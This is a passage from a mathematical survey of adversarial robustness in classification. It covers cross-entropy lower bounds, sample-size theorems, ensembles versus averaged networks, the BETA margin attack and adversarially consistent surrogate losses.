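All these bounds are for the 0-1 loss, but most networks are trained on cross-entropy. If a classifier gives the correct label probability v, its cross-entropy is −log v and its expected 0-1 loss is 1 − v. Since −log v ≥ 1 − v, the 0-1 bound also holds for cross-entropy, but a tighter bound exists. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) derives it for every loss that is convex in the classifier's probabilities and, for some choice of those probabilities, finite for all labels.

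For cross-entropy with a per-example budget, the packing constraints stay the same and only the objective changes. The value is the minimum of

−Σᵢ ∫ log ψᵢ dPᵢ,

where ψᵢ(x) again stands for the probability that the learner can guarantee for the correct label. In the two-class example, let a be this probability for the negatives at 0. The positives at 1 can have at most 1 − a, and those at 5 can have 1. The learner therefore minimizes −0.5 log a − 0.3 log(1 − a). The solution is a = 0.625, and the value is 0.529, compared with the 0-1 bound of 0.3. The classifier that reaches the 0-1 bound would be useless here. It gives the correct label of the positives at 1 a probability of zero, which makes its cross-entropy infinite.

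The solution also gives an optimal classifier. With φᵢ = log ψᵢ, it assigns class i the probability

fᵢ(x̃) = exp(−φᵢᶜ(x̃)) / Σⱼ exp(−φⱼᶜ(x̃)), where φᵢᶜ(x̃) = min over x in class i of [c(x, x̃) − φᵢ(x)].

This is the softmax function, commonly used for network outputs, applied to −φᵢᶜ. Under a per-example budget, exp(−φᵢᶜ(x̃)) is the largest ψᵢ among the examples of class i within ε of x̃, or zero if there are none. In the two-class example, any input between 0 and 1 is within ε of both, so the classifier outputs "negative" there with probability 0.625. At 5 it outputs "positive" with probability 1. Choosing the more probable label at each of these inputs gives the same answers as the first classifier in the table, although surrogate losses do not always agree so well with the 0-1 loss.

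The change of loss replaces the attacker's strict condition that each Qᵢ fit under M with a Kullback-Leibler penalty. The best M is then the sum of the Qᵢ, so the attacker maximizes the average uncertainty about the label after the learner sees the altered input (the conditional entropy), minus the transport cost.

García Trillos and García Trillos also study a family of losses, (1 − v^(1−α))/(1 − α), which equals the expected 0-1 loss at α = 0 and approaches cross-entropy as α tends to 1. The bound rises with α, so a bound for a smaller α also holds for a larger one. This helps when the cross-entropy problem is too hard to solve. In the two-class example, the bound is 0.3 at α = 0, 0.434 at α = 1/2 and 0.529 for cross-entropy.

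They computed bounds for two small datasets. The first had three classes of 20 random points in the plane. As the budget grew, the bounds rose to 2/3 for the 0-1 loss and log 3 (about 1.10) for cross-entropy, the values at which the attacker can confuse all the classes completely. The second had 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Allowing groups of three classes instead of two raised the bounds, but only slightly at small budgets. When the budget limited the change to each pixel, the bounds rose in steps, because the distances between images cluster around certain values. The solver failed to converge for cross-entropy at large budgets of this kind, so only the bounds for smaller α were available.

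An optimal classifier may have to be discontinuous under a per-example budget. Suppose the negatives are spread evenly between −1 and 0, the positives between 2 and 3, and ε is 1. The attacker can move negatives up to 1 and positives down to 1, so a classifier with zero risk has to switch from certainty about one class to certainty about the other exactly at 1. Carlier and Sylvestre (2025), in *On a Class of Adversarial Classification Problems which admit a Continuous Solution*, prove that for two classes a continuous optimal classifier exists if the attack cost is continuous and the inputs lie in a compact space. The losses must also be convex functions of a real-valued score, fall as the score moves towards the correct class, and grow without limit as it moves away. The cost d/τ, for example, is continuous, and with cross-entropy it ensures that no fᵢ in the formula above changes by more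 than 1/τ per unit of distance.

### How much data the bound needs

P is unknown, so researchers calculate the bound on a sample. On average, the result is no higher than the value on P, because the learner can fit its classifier to the sample. The difference can be large. If both classes have the same continuous distribution, no classifier can have a risk below 1/2 on P, even without an attacker. But in a sample no two inputs coincide, so a classifier can memorize every label, and the bound is zero for a small enough budget. The bounds on images may be low partly because the samples contain few images.

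Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove a central limit theorem for the value on a sample. Write val(Pₙ) for the value on n random examples, with the 0-1 loss, and E for its average over samples. Then, as n grows,

√n · (val(Pₙ) − E val(Pₙ)) tends to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance Var g(x, y),

where g(x, y) is the optimal gᵢ(x) from the packing problem for the class i = y. Since each gᵢ lies between 0 and 1, this variance is at most 1/4. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of the computed value is thus about 0.005 at most, whatever the dimension of the data.

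The two-class example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but we can still check the variance formula on it by hand. For a large sample, the value is almost always the share of examples at 1, which has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/n. The optimal g is 0 at 1 and 1 elsewhere, so Var g is also 0.3 × 0.7. With 1,000 examples, the computed value is typically within about 0.015 of 0.3.

However, the theorem describes how far val(Pₙ) is from its average, and that average may still be well below the value on P. Kim and Kwon's second theorem removes this bias by adding random noise to the inputs. The sample value then centres on the population value, but both values are for the noisy data.

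Both theorems need a smooth attack cost, such as (d/ε)ᵖ with p > 1, and a unique optimal g. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove that g is unique if each class has a density on a connected region and some of the probability stays unpaired. The theorems exclude a hard budget because a small change in the data can then make the value jump. In Kim and Kwon's example, three equally likely classes are at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the budget is 1, and distance is the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. The attacker can bring all three classes to the origin, so the value is 2/3. If the third class moves even slightly left, it can no longer meet either of the others, and the value falls to 1/3.

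The sample size matters more when using the classifier that is optimal on the sample. Kim and Kwon bound its expected excess adversarial risk on P by a constant times n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions, so halving the bound takes 2ᵈ times as much data. For data in a bounded region, d can be roughly the dimension of the data rather than the number of pixels. But even with the estimate of 26 dimensions for CIFAR-10, halving the bound takes about 67 million times as much data. The classifier may do better than this upper bound guarantees.

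### The cost of finding a good classifier

The lowest risk assumes a learner that can choose any classifier, and a real network may have no parameters that come close to that risk. The formula for the optimal classifier doesn't solve the problem either, because on a sample it determines an answer only within ε of some training example. A new image is usually farther away than that, so its answer is arbitrary.

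Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give an algorithm with a guarantee on new data for two classes, when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. The labels may be arbitrary. They compare their result with the best classifier whose boundary is not too large, meaning that for every r, the probability of an input within r of the boundary is at most Kr. For example, K is a constant for a ball and at most proportional to √(log m) for a region enclosed by m flat boundaries. Let opt_K be the lowest error rate on clean data among such classifiers. For a budget ε in Euclidean distance, the algorithm finds a classifier with

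adversarial risk ≤ opt_K + O(Kε).

The natural approach would be to fit a polynomial to the labels while limiting how much it can vary within ε of each input. But finding the largest and smallest values of a polynomial in a ball is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues instead fit a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra coordinate a. Q(x, 0) predicts the label, while Q(x, a) and Q(x, −a) serve as upper and lower bounds on the prediction within distance a of x. To make them so, the algorithm requires that

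‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

Suppose we start at (x, a) and move x in any direction while a decreases at the same speed. The condition ensures that Q never rises as we move, so its value when a reaches 0 is at most Q(x, a). The lower bound works the same way. The condition is convex, so the algorithm can search for a suitable Q efficiently. It enforces the condition only approximately and on average, then smooths the polynomial to compensate. It then picks a random threshold and labels points positive where the prediction exceeds it, much like the classifiers h_t that replaced lotteries in the two-class game.

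The running time for this guarantee is d to a power of about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but for ε = 0.1 the exponent is on the order of 100. Algorithms that learn only from estimated averages over the data already need time d^Ω(K²/η²) to come within η of opt_K on clean data, so robustness is not the main reason for the long running time. When Kε is at most of the order of η, the algorithm of Lange and colleagues matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors in the exponent and is also robust. Its guarantee is still relative to opt_K, not the transport bound, so it need not come close to the lowest risk when the classifiers that reach that risk have large boundaries.

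## A lottery over models compared with one averaged network

A real learner is limited to some family of models and chooses a measure ν over their parameters. Its risk depends on whether it samples a model from ν for each input or averages the models' outputs. In the three-point game, an even split between f₁ and f₂ has an adversarial risk of 3/4 with sampling but only 1/2 with averaging. Most of the equilibrium theorems so far were about sampling. Averaging usually makes the payoff nonlinear in ν, in which case some of those theorems need changes.

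### Two uses of one measure

Write g(θ, x) for the output of the model with parameters θ on the input x. A lottery draws a new θ from ν for each query, so its expected loss on an example is

∫ ℓ(g(θ, x), y) dν(θ).

This is linear in ν for every loss ℓ.

A two-layer network instead combines the outputs of many simple units, its neurons. In the main example of García Trillos and García Trillos, a neuron with parameters θ = (a, b) outputs g(θ, x) = a·σ(b·x), where σ is a fixed activation function such as the ReLU, σ(s) = max(s, 0). The network outputs the average

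h_ν(x) = ∫ g(θ, x) dν(θ).

If the network has N neurons, ν puts probability 1/N on each. A general ν describes a network of unlimited width. The output h_ν(x) is linear in ν, but the loss ℓ(h_ν(x), y) is generally not, because ℓ is nonlinear in the output. The network is deterministic, so an attacker who knows ν can compute its output exactly.

The learner can also average whole networks, where θ is all the weights of one network. It must then run every network on every input, whereas a lottery runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag put the extra computation for the best averaged ensembles at four to five times that of a single network, and they recommend lotteries mainly for avoiding this extra computation.

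### The squared loss

Suppose the correct output is 1, and ν puts probability 1/2 on a neuron that outputs 3 and 1/2 on one that outputs −1. Each neuron's output is off by 2, so a lottery that draws one of them at random has an expected squared loss of 4. The average output is 1, so the averaged network has a loss of 0.

Jensen's inequality covers the general case. If ℓ is convex in the output, then

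ℓ(h_ν(x), y) ≤ ∫ ℓ(g(θ, x), y) dν(θ).

For the squared loss, the two sides of the inequality differ by the variance of the outputs, which is 4 in the example. The inequality holds at every altered input, including the worst one for the averaged network, so with a convex loss the averaged network never has a higher adversarial risk than the lottery over the same models.

Averaging N neurons drawn at random from ν gives cases between the lottery and the full average. In the example, the expected loss is 4/N, which equals the lottery's loss when N = 1 and approaches 0 as N grows. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) shows that, for training without an attacker and under mild assumptions, the lowest risk with N neurons is within a constant times 1/N of the lowest risk over all measures. A measure thus describes a wide network well.

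Expanding the square shows where the nonlinearity comes from. Averaged over the attacked distribution Q, the loss of the network is

F(ν, Q) = E[y²] − 2 ∫ A(θ) dν(θ) + ∫∫ K(θ, θ′) dν(θ) dν(θ′),

where A(θ) = E[y·g(θ, x)] measures how well a neuron agrees with the correct outputs, and K(θ, θ′) = E[g(θ, x)·g(θ′, x)] measures how far two neurons agree with each other. The lottery has the same first two terms, but its last term is the single integral ∫ K(θ, θ) dν(θ), which compares each neuron only with itself.

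In the example, the first two terms add up to 1 − 2 = −1. The lottery's last term is (9 + 1)/2 = 5, so its loss is 4. The network's double integral also includes the products of the two different neurons, which are negative here and let the neurons cancel each other's errors. The integral is (9 − 3 − 3 + 1)/4 = 1, so the network's loss is 0.

F is convex in ν because, along the line (1 − t)ν₀ + tν₁, it is quadratic in t with a nonnegative t² coefficient, E[(h_ν₁(x) − h_ν₀(x))²].

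### The first variation depends on ν

With a linear payoff, the learner's first variation V depends only on Q. Differentiating the formula for F gives instead

V(θ) = 2 ∫ K(θ, θ′) dν(θ′) − 2A(θ) = 2 E[(h_ν(x) − y)·g(θ, x)].

With squared loss, the benefit of adding a neuron depends on the neurons already there through the factor 2(h_ν(x) − y). A neuron helps if its output tends to have the opposite sign to the network's current error, h_ν(x) − y. For other smooth losses, the factor is the derivative of ℓ with respect to the network's output.

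The table follows the example as the probability p of the neuron that outputs 3 goes from 1 to 1/2.

| p | Network's output | Network's loss | V of the neuron that outputs 3 | V of the neuron that outputs −1 | Lottery's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | −4 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At p = 1, moving probability to the other neuron lowers the network's loss at a rate of 16 per unit of probability. The rate falls to 8 at p = 3/4 and to 0 at p = 1/2. The lottery's expected loss stays at 4 for every p, because each neuron has a loss of 4 on its own.

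At an equilibrium, V is still constant on the support of ν and no lower anywhere else. Since F is convex, this condition still guarantees that ν is a best response to Q. But the constant no longer has to equal the value of the game. Suppose the correct output is 0 or 2 with equal probability, instead of always 1. The even split is still the best choice and V is still 0 for both neurons, but the loss is 1.

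The learner's best response also no longer has to be a point mass, since either neuron alone has a loss of 4. Calculating the Nikaido-Isoda error therefore requires minimizing F over all measures instead of searching for a single best θ. By convexity, the learner can gain at most the average of V under ν minus the minimum of V. At p = 3/4 this bound is 4 − (−2) = 6, while the true gain is 1.

### When the order of play still makes no difference

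Because h_ν is linear in ν, any loss that is convex in the output gives a payoff that is convex in ν. García Trillos and García Trillos give the squared and logistic losses as examples. *Mean-field Analysis of Generalization Errors* (2023) lists the absolute loss, which is also convex, among the losses for such networks. The payoff is still linear in the attacker's measure, and Fan's minimax theorem requires only convexity in ν. The argument that Meunier and colleagues used for lotteries therefore also works for wide networks if the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the example. A continuous loss and activation function meet both conditions when the parameters and data are restricted to compact sets, and the learner then also has an optimal ν.

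In this game, the optimal ν is a single network that the learner can use without tossing a coin. A lottery over several wide networks would not help either. Their average is another wide network, and by Jensen's inequality it has at most the same loss on every altered example. (Whether training finds the optimal ν is a separate matter, because gradient descent moves neurons gradually and cannot mix measures at will.)

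The 0-1 loss of a weighted vote is not convex in ν. Each model predicts a label, and the label with the most weight under ν wins. Suppose there are two possible labels, and one vote has 60% of its weight on the correct label for example 1 and none for example 2, while another vote has the reverse. Each misclassifies one example. Their equal mixture has only 30% of its weight on the correct label for each example, so it misclassifies both. Its loss is higher than that of either vote, so the loss lacks even the quasi-convexity that Sion's theorem requires.

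The order of play can matter when the learner combines classifiers by weighted vote instead of drawing one at random. Suppose the learner weights the two constant classifiers, and the attacker is free to choose both the input and its label. For any weights, the vote gives every input the same label. An attacker that moves second can choose the other label and cause a loss of 1, but one that first commits to a distribution over inputs and labels can cause a loss of at most 1/2. The duality gap is therefore 1/2. With a lottery over the same classifiers, the value is 1/2 in either order.

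### Lotteries and votes under attack

In the game with three classifiers that each err on a different example, the uniform lottery errs one time in three, while a majority vote never errs. The error rates are the same with a pinned attacker if the three examples are altered versions of one clean example. The attacker can fool each classifier separately, so each has an adversarial risk of 1, but no alteration fools two of them at once.

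A lottery over M classifiers that each have an adversarial risk of R has a risk of at least R/M, because the attacker can attack the one most likely to be drawn. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove a similar bound for two classifiers with unequal risks. They add that real pairs of networks rarely benefit much from a lottery, since an alteration that fools one network often fools the other.

The pair of networks that Pinot and colleagues trained had seemed more robust than a single adversarially trained network, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, and Dbouk and Shanbhag both defeated it with stronger attacks. Pinot and colleagues had used the two networks with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, although two classifiers never need unequal probabilities when attacks are not penalized.

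A vote can also be worse than a lottery. If each of the three classifiers is right on a different one of the three examples and wrong on the other two, the lottery errs two times in three and the majority vote always errs. A majority vote can err at an altered input only if classifiers with at least half of the total weight err there, and the lottery's loss at that input is then at least 1/2. The vote's adversarial risk is therefore at most twice the lottery's, and it reaches that bound with the two constant classifiers.

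With two classes and no penalty on attacks, a vote with the right threshold always does at least as well as the lottery, but that threshold may not be one half. If all three examples in the last case are positive, a vote makes no mistakes if it answers "positive" whenever models with more than a quarter of the weight do. With three classes, every vote may do worse than the lottery. In the triangle with sides of 1.9, the lottery beat every deterministic classifier, including every vote.

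*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to turn a lottery over models into a fixed vote after training, by drawing several models once and taking their majority vote on every input. With high probability, the vote's adversarial loss is closely related to the lottery's, and the number of draws needed for this grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the attacker. Part of the aim is to give the same input the same label every time, which matters in critical decisions.

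### A linear payoff through the margin

The margin of a vote can be linear in ν, although its error is not. Zhang and colleagues define the margin as the weight on the correct label minus the largest weight on any wrong one. If the attacker chooses the wrong label as well as the training example and its alteration, the difference between the two labels' weights is linear in ν. They look for the ν that maximizes the smallest margin over all these choices, which is a game with a linear payoff, and only then use ν as a vote.

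They also prove that the resulting vote is right on every altered training example exactly when there is a fixed τ > 0 such that, for every distribution over the attacker's choices, some single classifier gives the correct label more often than the named wrong one by at least τ. In the three-classifier game, for every such distribution, some classifier is right at least two thirds of the time, so τ = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The uniform vote has this same margin on every example.

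None of the classifiers has to be robust on its own. An earlier boosting method by Abernethy and colleagues required classifiers that were right on all alterations of an example at once. Zhang and colleagues prove that this requirement is strictly stronger than their own, and that no boosting method can guarantee a perfect vote under a weaker condition than theirs.

Wang and Chizat apply the same idea to neurons. Each neuron has a weight vector θ of length 1 and comes in two copies, one that adds σ(θ·x) to the output and one that subtracts it. The learner spreads a probability measure ν over all the copies. For a label y of −1 or +1, the margin is

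y·h_ν(x) = ∫ ±y·σ(θ·x) dν(θ),

with a plus for the adding copies and a minus for the subtracting ones. This is linear in ν. The learner maximizes it, so its loss is minus the margin. Because ν has a total probability of 1, the learner cannot raise the margin by simply multiplying all the output weights by ten, which would leave every predicted label unchanged.

The attacker may choose any probability measure on the points within Euclidean distance r of a training point, each with that training point's label. It can move inputs and reweight the training points, even to zero, but it cannot change labels. The learner has to maximize the smallest margin in the discs of radius r around the training points.

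If the attacker could not reweight the data, the payoff would still be linear, but the learner would maximize the average of the discs' smallest margins. This is a poor goal for classification, because margins of 3 and −1 have a higher average than margins of 0.5 and 0.5, even though the first pair includes a mistake. When the attacker can reweight the data, the learner instead maximizes the smallest margin across all the discs, and if that margin is positive, the network classifies every point in every disc correctly. In Wang and Chizat's experiments with five training points, a trained network of 100 neurons classified all the discs correctly for both r = 0.2 and r = 0.3.

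That freedom makes a useless network optimal when the classes overlap. If two training points with opposite labels are at most 2r apart, the attacker can move both to the same place, where their margins are m and −m, so the smallest margin is at most 0. The learner can guarantee 0 by giving the two copies of every neuron equal weight, which makes the output zero everywhere. One pair of points this close is enough, however well separated the rest of the data are.

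## When learner and attacker need different objectives

Standard adversarial training replaces the 0-1 loss with a surrogate, usually cross-entropy, for both players. The game is still zero-sum, but its payoff is no longer the error rate. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), Robey, Latorre and colleagues argue that this substitution is sound for the learner but not for the attacker.

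### What an upper bound does for each player

A network gives each class a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the most probable class. If the prediction is wrong, some other class is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most 1/2. The cross-entropy (−log of that probability) is then at least log 2, or about 0.69. Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is therefore an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. For example, a learner that reduces its average cross-entropy to 0.069 has an error rate of at most 10%.

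The attacker wants to raise the error rate, and raising an upper bound on it may achieve nothing. Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, the correct one is A, and the attacker can choose between two altered versions of an example:

| Logits of A, B and C | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 | 1.03 | A (correct) |
| 2.0, 2.1, −5 | 0.74 | B (wrong) |

An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy picks the version that the network still classifies correctly. To see why, let the lead Mⱼ of a wrong class j be its logit minus the logit of the correct class. The cross-entropy is then

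log(1 + Σⱼ exp(Mⱼ)).

This sums contributions from all the wrong classes, but an error requires only one of them to have a positive lead. Two classes slightly behind A contribute more than one class slightly ahead of it.

With K classes, the cross-entropy of a correct answer can be anything up to log K, which it approaches when all the classes are nearly tied. On CIFAR-10, a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 2.30 can come from either a right or a wrong answer. With two classes there is no such range, because the cross-entropy depends only on the wrong class's lead over the correct one and rises with it. Maximizing the cross-entropy therefore also maximizes that lead.

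An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy exactly can still miss an input that the network misclassifies. Robey and colleagues give an example in the plane where the logits at a point (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, the clean input is (0, −1), and the first class is correct. Suppose the attacker may move the input a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. The highest cross-entropy it can reach is 0.97, at (0, −0.2), where the network still picks the correct class. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives a lower cross-entropy, 0.92, but causes an error. Maximizing cross-entropy fails in this way for every distance limit between about 0.71, where errors first become possible, and 1.

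Robey and colleagues conclude that training against such an attacker guarantees no improvement in robustness, which is too strong. If the attacker finds the highest cross-entropy for every example, and these maxima average 0.069, then the adversarial risk is at most 10%, because any altered input that is misclassified has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 (about 0.69). But this guarantee is useful only when the average is small, and once the average exceeds log 2, the limit it puts on the risk is above 100%.

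### The margin attack

Robey and colleagues let the learner keep cross-entropy and give the attacker the largest lead of any wrong class. The learner's problem becomes

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P [ ℓ(θ, (x\*, y)) ],

where x\* is an altered input that maximizes

max over j ≠ y of Mⱼ(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

This is a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization problem contains the solution of another. It is not a zero-sum game, because the attacker's gain is no longer the learner's loss.

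The attacker's new objective is smooth for each wrong class, and it is exact. If the largest lead within the budget is positive, the network misclassifies the altered input that achieves it, and if the largest lead is negative, no permitted alteration causes an error. In the three-class example, the largest leads are −0.1 and 0.1, so the attacker picks the version with a lead of 0.1, which fools the network.

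Their attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), works as follows:

1. Start a separate altered version of the example for each wrong class.
2. Move each version by gradient steps that raise the lead of its own class, projecting it back whenever it exceeds the budget.
3. After a fixed number of steps, keep the version with the largest lead.

The learner then takes an ordinary gradient step on the cross-entropy of that version. With ten classes, the method requires nine attacks on every example, so training is much slower than the standard loop. The guarantee assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, but gradient ascent on a neural network may miss it.

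A variant uses all nine versions, weighting each in proportion to exp(μMⱼ). Robey and colleagues derive it by replacing the largest lead with (1/μ) log Σⱼ exp(μMⱼ). This expression is an upper bound on the largest lead, although they describe it as a lower bound. For small μ, it can score a correct answer above an error, as cross-entropy does. In the three-class example, μ = 1 gives 0.59 for the correct answer and 0.10 for the error, while μ = 10 gives −0.03 and 0.10, so the error correctly scores higher. The wrong ordering at small μ affects only the weights, since each version still maximizes the lead of its own class.

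### Results on CIFAR-10

The experiments, published in 2023 and in the ICLR 2024 version, used a ResNet-18 network and a budget of 8/255. TRADES and MART in the table are common variants of adversarial training. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks, first for the saved network that did best on validation data and then for the network at the end of training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy at the end | Under attack, best saved network | Under attack, at the end |
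|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 steps | 83.21% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.42% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 77.20% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.30% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 81.72% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA's main advantage is at the end of training. The other methods suffer from robust overfitting and lose two to four percentage points after their peak, while BETA loses almost nothing. If training stops at each method's peak, the methods are within two percentage points of each other.

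Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. But the experiment covers only one architecture and one dataset, and BETA also uses far more computation on each attack. Liu and colleagues reduced the same overfitting by accounting for the difference between the sample and P, so the attacker's objective is probably not the only cause.

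BETA can also test the robustness of trained networks. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of the time, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times as fast. But one of AutoAttack's components, which also targets particular wrong classes, did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks with the same number of steps. The results therefore support attacking the wrong classes separately more than BETA in particular.

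Later work has not generally adopted the separate objectives. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) writes adversarial training as a bilevel problem but uses cross-entropy for both players. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) reports that bilevel algorithms generally did better than standard adversarial training and TRADES on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the attacker's and defender's aims are not exact opposites. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) keeps a zero-sum game and derives a safety guarantee from its equilibrium.

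### Fixed points that are not the learner's best choice

Separate objectives make the training loop harder to justify. In the standard loop, the learner updates θ as if the altered input would stay fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this when a single altered input is worst, because that input already maximizes the learner's loss, and the small shift that follows an update hardly changes the loss. In BETA's loop, the learner also treats the altered input as fixed, but that input maximizes the lead instead of the cross-entropy, so the update ignores a shift that can noticeably change the cross-entropy.

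Such a loop searches for a fixed point, a model that is a best response to the attack it induces. Whatever the attacker's objective, a fixed point exists if the parameters form a compact convex set, the loss is continuous and convex in them, and the attacker's distribution changes continuously with the model. The proof follows Glicksberg's proof that mixed equilibria exist.

In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium, the learner's equilibrium strategy also minimizes its worst-case loss. This guarantee no longer holds when the attacker has a different objective. Suppose the learner wants to minimize errors and can keep an old model or switch to a new one. The attacker wants to maximize cross-entropy and can raise the scores of all the wrong classes a little (a spread attack) or the score of one wrong class a lot (a focused attack).

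| | Spread attack | Focused attack |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% errors, cross-entropy 1.0 | 50% errors, cross-entropy 0.8 |
| New model | 10% errors, cross-entropy 0.6 | 40% errors, cross-entropy 0.9 |

The new model makes fewer errors than the old one against either attack, so it is always the learner's best response. The attacker's best response to the new model is the focused attack, so this pair is the only fixed point, and its error rate is 40%. The error rate would have been 20% if the learner had kept the old model, because the attacker would then have used the spread attack.

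Keeping the old model is wise only if the attacker continues to maximize cross-entropy. An attacker that wanted to cause errors would use the focused attack against both models, and the new model would then make fewer errors (40% instead of 50%). The learner therefore needs to know its real attackers' goals as well as their capabilities.

### Which surrogates lead to the lowest adversarial risk

With two classes, the attacker loses nothing by maximizing a surrogate, even if it commits first. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves that every attacked distribution that is optimal against the surrogate is also optimal against the 0-1 loss. The learner can still go wrong by minimizing the surrogate, because a classifier may come arbitrarily close to the lowest surrogate risk without coming close to the lowest adversarial risk.

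Suppose the label y is −1 or +1, the classifier predicts the sign of a score f(x), and the surrogate loss is φ(y·f(x)). Cross-entropy is φ(s) = log(1 + exp(−s)). A surrogate is adversarially consistent if any sequence of scores that brings the adversarial surrogate risk toward its minimum also brings the adversarial risk toward its minimum. Without an attacker, a convex φ is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as cross-entropy does. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that with an attacker, no convex surrogate is consistent for every data distribution.

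Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give a short example in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball, and the budget equals the ball's diameter, so the attacker can move any example to any point of the ball. The lowest adversarial risk is 1/2, which giving every example the same label achieves. The lowest cross-entropy is log 2, or about 0.693, which a score of zero everywhere achieves. Now let the score be 1/n at the centre of the ball and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker moves the negatives to the centre and the positives away from it, and every answer is wrong. The cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(1/n)), which is 0.698 for n = 100 and approaches its minimum as n grows, while the adversarial risk stays at 1.

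The problem arises at inputs where both labels are equally likely. The expected loss of a score s is then (φ(s) + φ(−s))/2, which for a convex φ is never lower than φ(0), so a score near zero is close to optimal. This does no harm without an attacker, because either label is wrong half of the time. But an attacker can exploit a score that changes sign between nearby inputs to cause errors on both classes. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) had already explained in this way why convex losses fail for linear models.

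Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only obstacle. A surrogate is adversarially consistent exactly when some score s satisfies

(φ(s) + φ(−s))/2 < φ(0).

The ρ-margin loss passes this test. It is 1 for s ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at s = ρ, and stays there. At s = ρ the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is 1/2, while φ(0) is 1, so the learner does better by committing to a label than by keeping its score near zero. In the example with the ball, the wavering scores have a ρ-margin loss of 1 and a constant answer has 1/2, so the surrogate correctly ranks the wavering scores as worse. However, the loss is flat for every wrong answer, so its gradient is zero on the examples that most need correcting.

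*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) had seemed to rule out any such surrogate by proving that no continuous surrogate is consistent without assumptions about the data. But it counts a score of exactly zero as an error for both classes, whereas the usual convention gives zero one of the two labels. Meunier and colleagues warn that the paper's convention can lead to inaccurate results.

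### When cross-entropy is good enough

A convex surrogate can still be consistent for a particular distribution. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that, if the data have a density, this happens exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique up to differences that don't affect the adversarial risk. Two optimal classifiers may then have different "positive" regions, as long as every region that lies between them is also optimal.

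For the two normal classes with means of −1 and 1, Frank shows that the optimal robust classifier is unique in this sense exactly when the budget is below 1, half the distance between the means. At a budget of 0.5, minimizing cross-entropy therefore leads to the lowest adversarial risk, 30.9%. At a budget of 1.5, "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal, with a risk of 1/2, but the classifier with its boundary at 0 lies between them and has a risk of 69.1%. If its scores are 1/n to the right of 0 and −1/n to the left, its adversarial cross-entropy again approaches the minimum of log 2 as n grows, while its risk stays at 69.1%.

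Equivalently, the optimal robust classifier is unique exactly when some optimal attack leaves no probability on inputs where the two classes are equally likely. At a budget of 0.5, the attacked classes are equally likely only at 0, which has probability zero. At 1.5, the attacker can make the two class distributions identical, so the classes are equally likely everywhere.

In this example, cross-entropy fails only when the budget is so large that no classifier can beat guessing, but Frank cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive budget, even though the best classifier on clean data is unique. General conditions for uniqueness are still unknown. At small budgets, however, the optimal robust classifiers cannot differ much. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove that if the best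 classifier on clean data has a smooth boundary and the class densities cross cleanly there, then in any bounded region all optimal robust classifiers lie within a distance proportional to ε of it. If the boundary has corners, the distance is proportional to √ε.

Consistency describes only the limit, and training always stops short of it. Frank also bounds how much the remaining surrogate risk matters. Suppose that under some optimal attack, the probability of a positive label is at least α away from 1/2 at every altered input. Let C(p) be the lowest expected surrogate loss at an input where that probability is p. Then

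excess adversarial risk ≤ 2.62 / (φ(0) − C(1/2 − α)) × excess surrogate risk,

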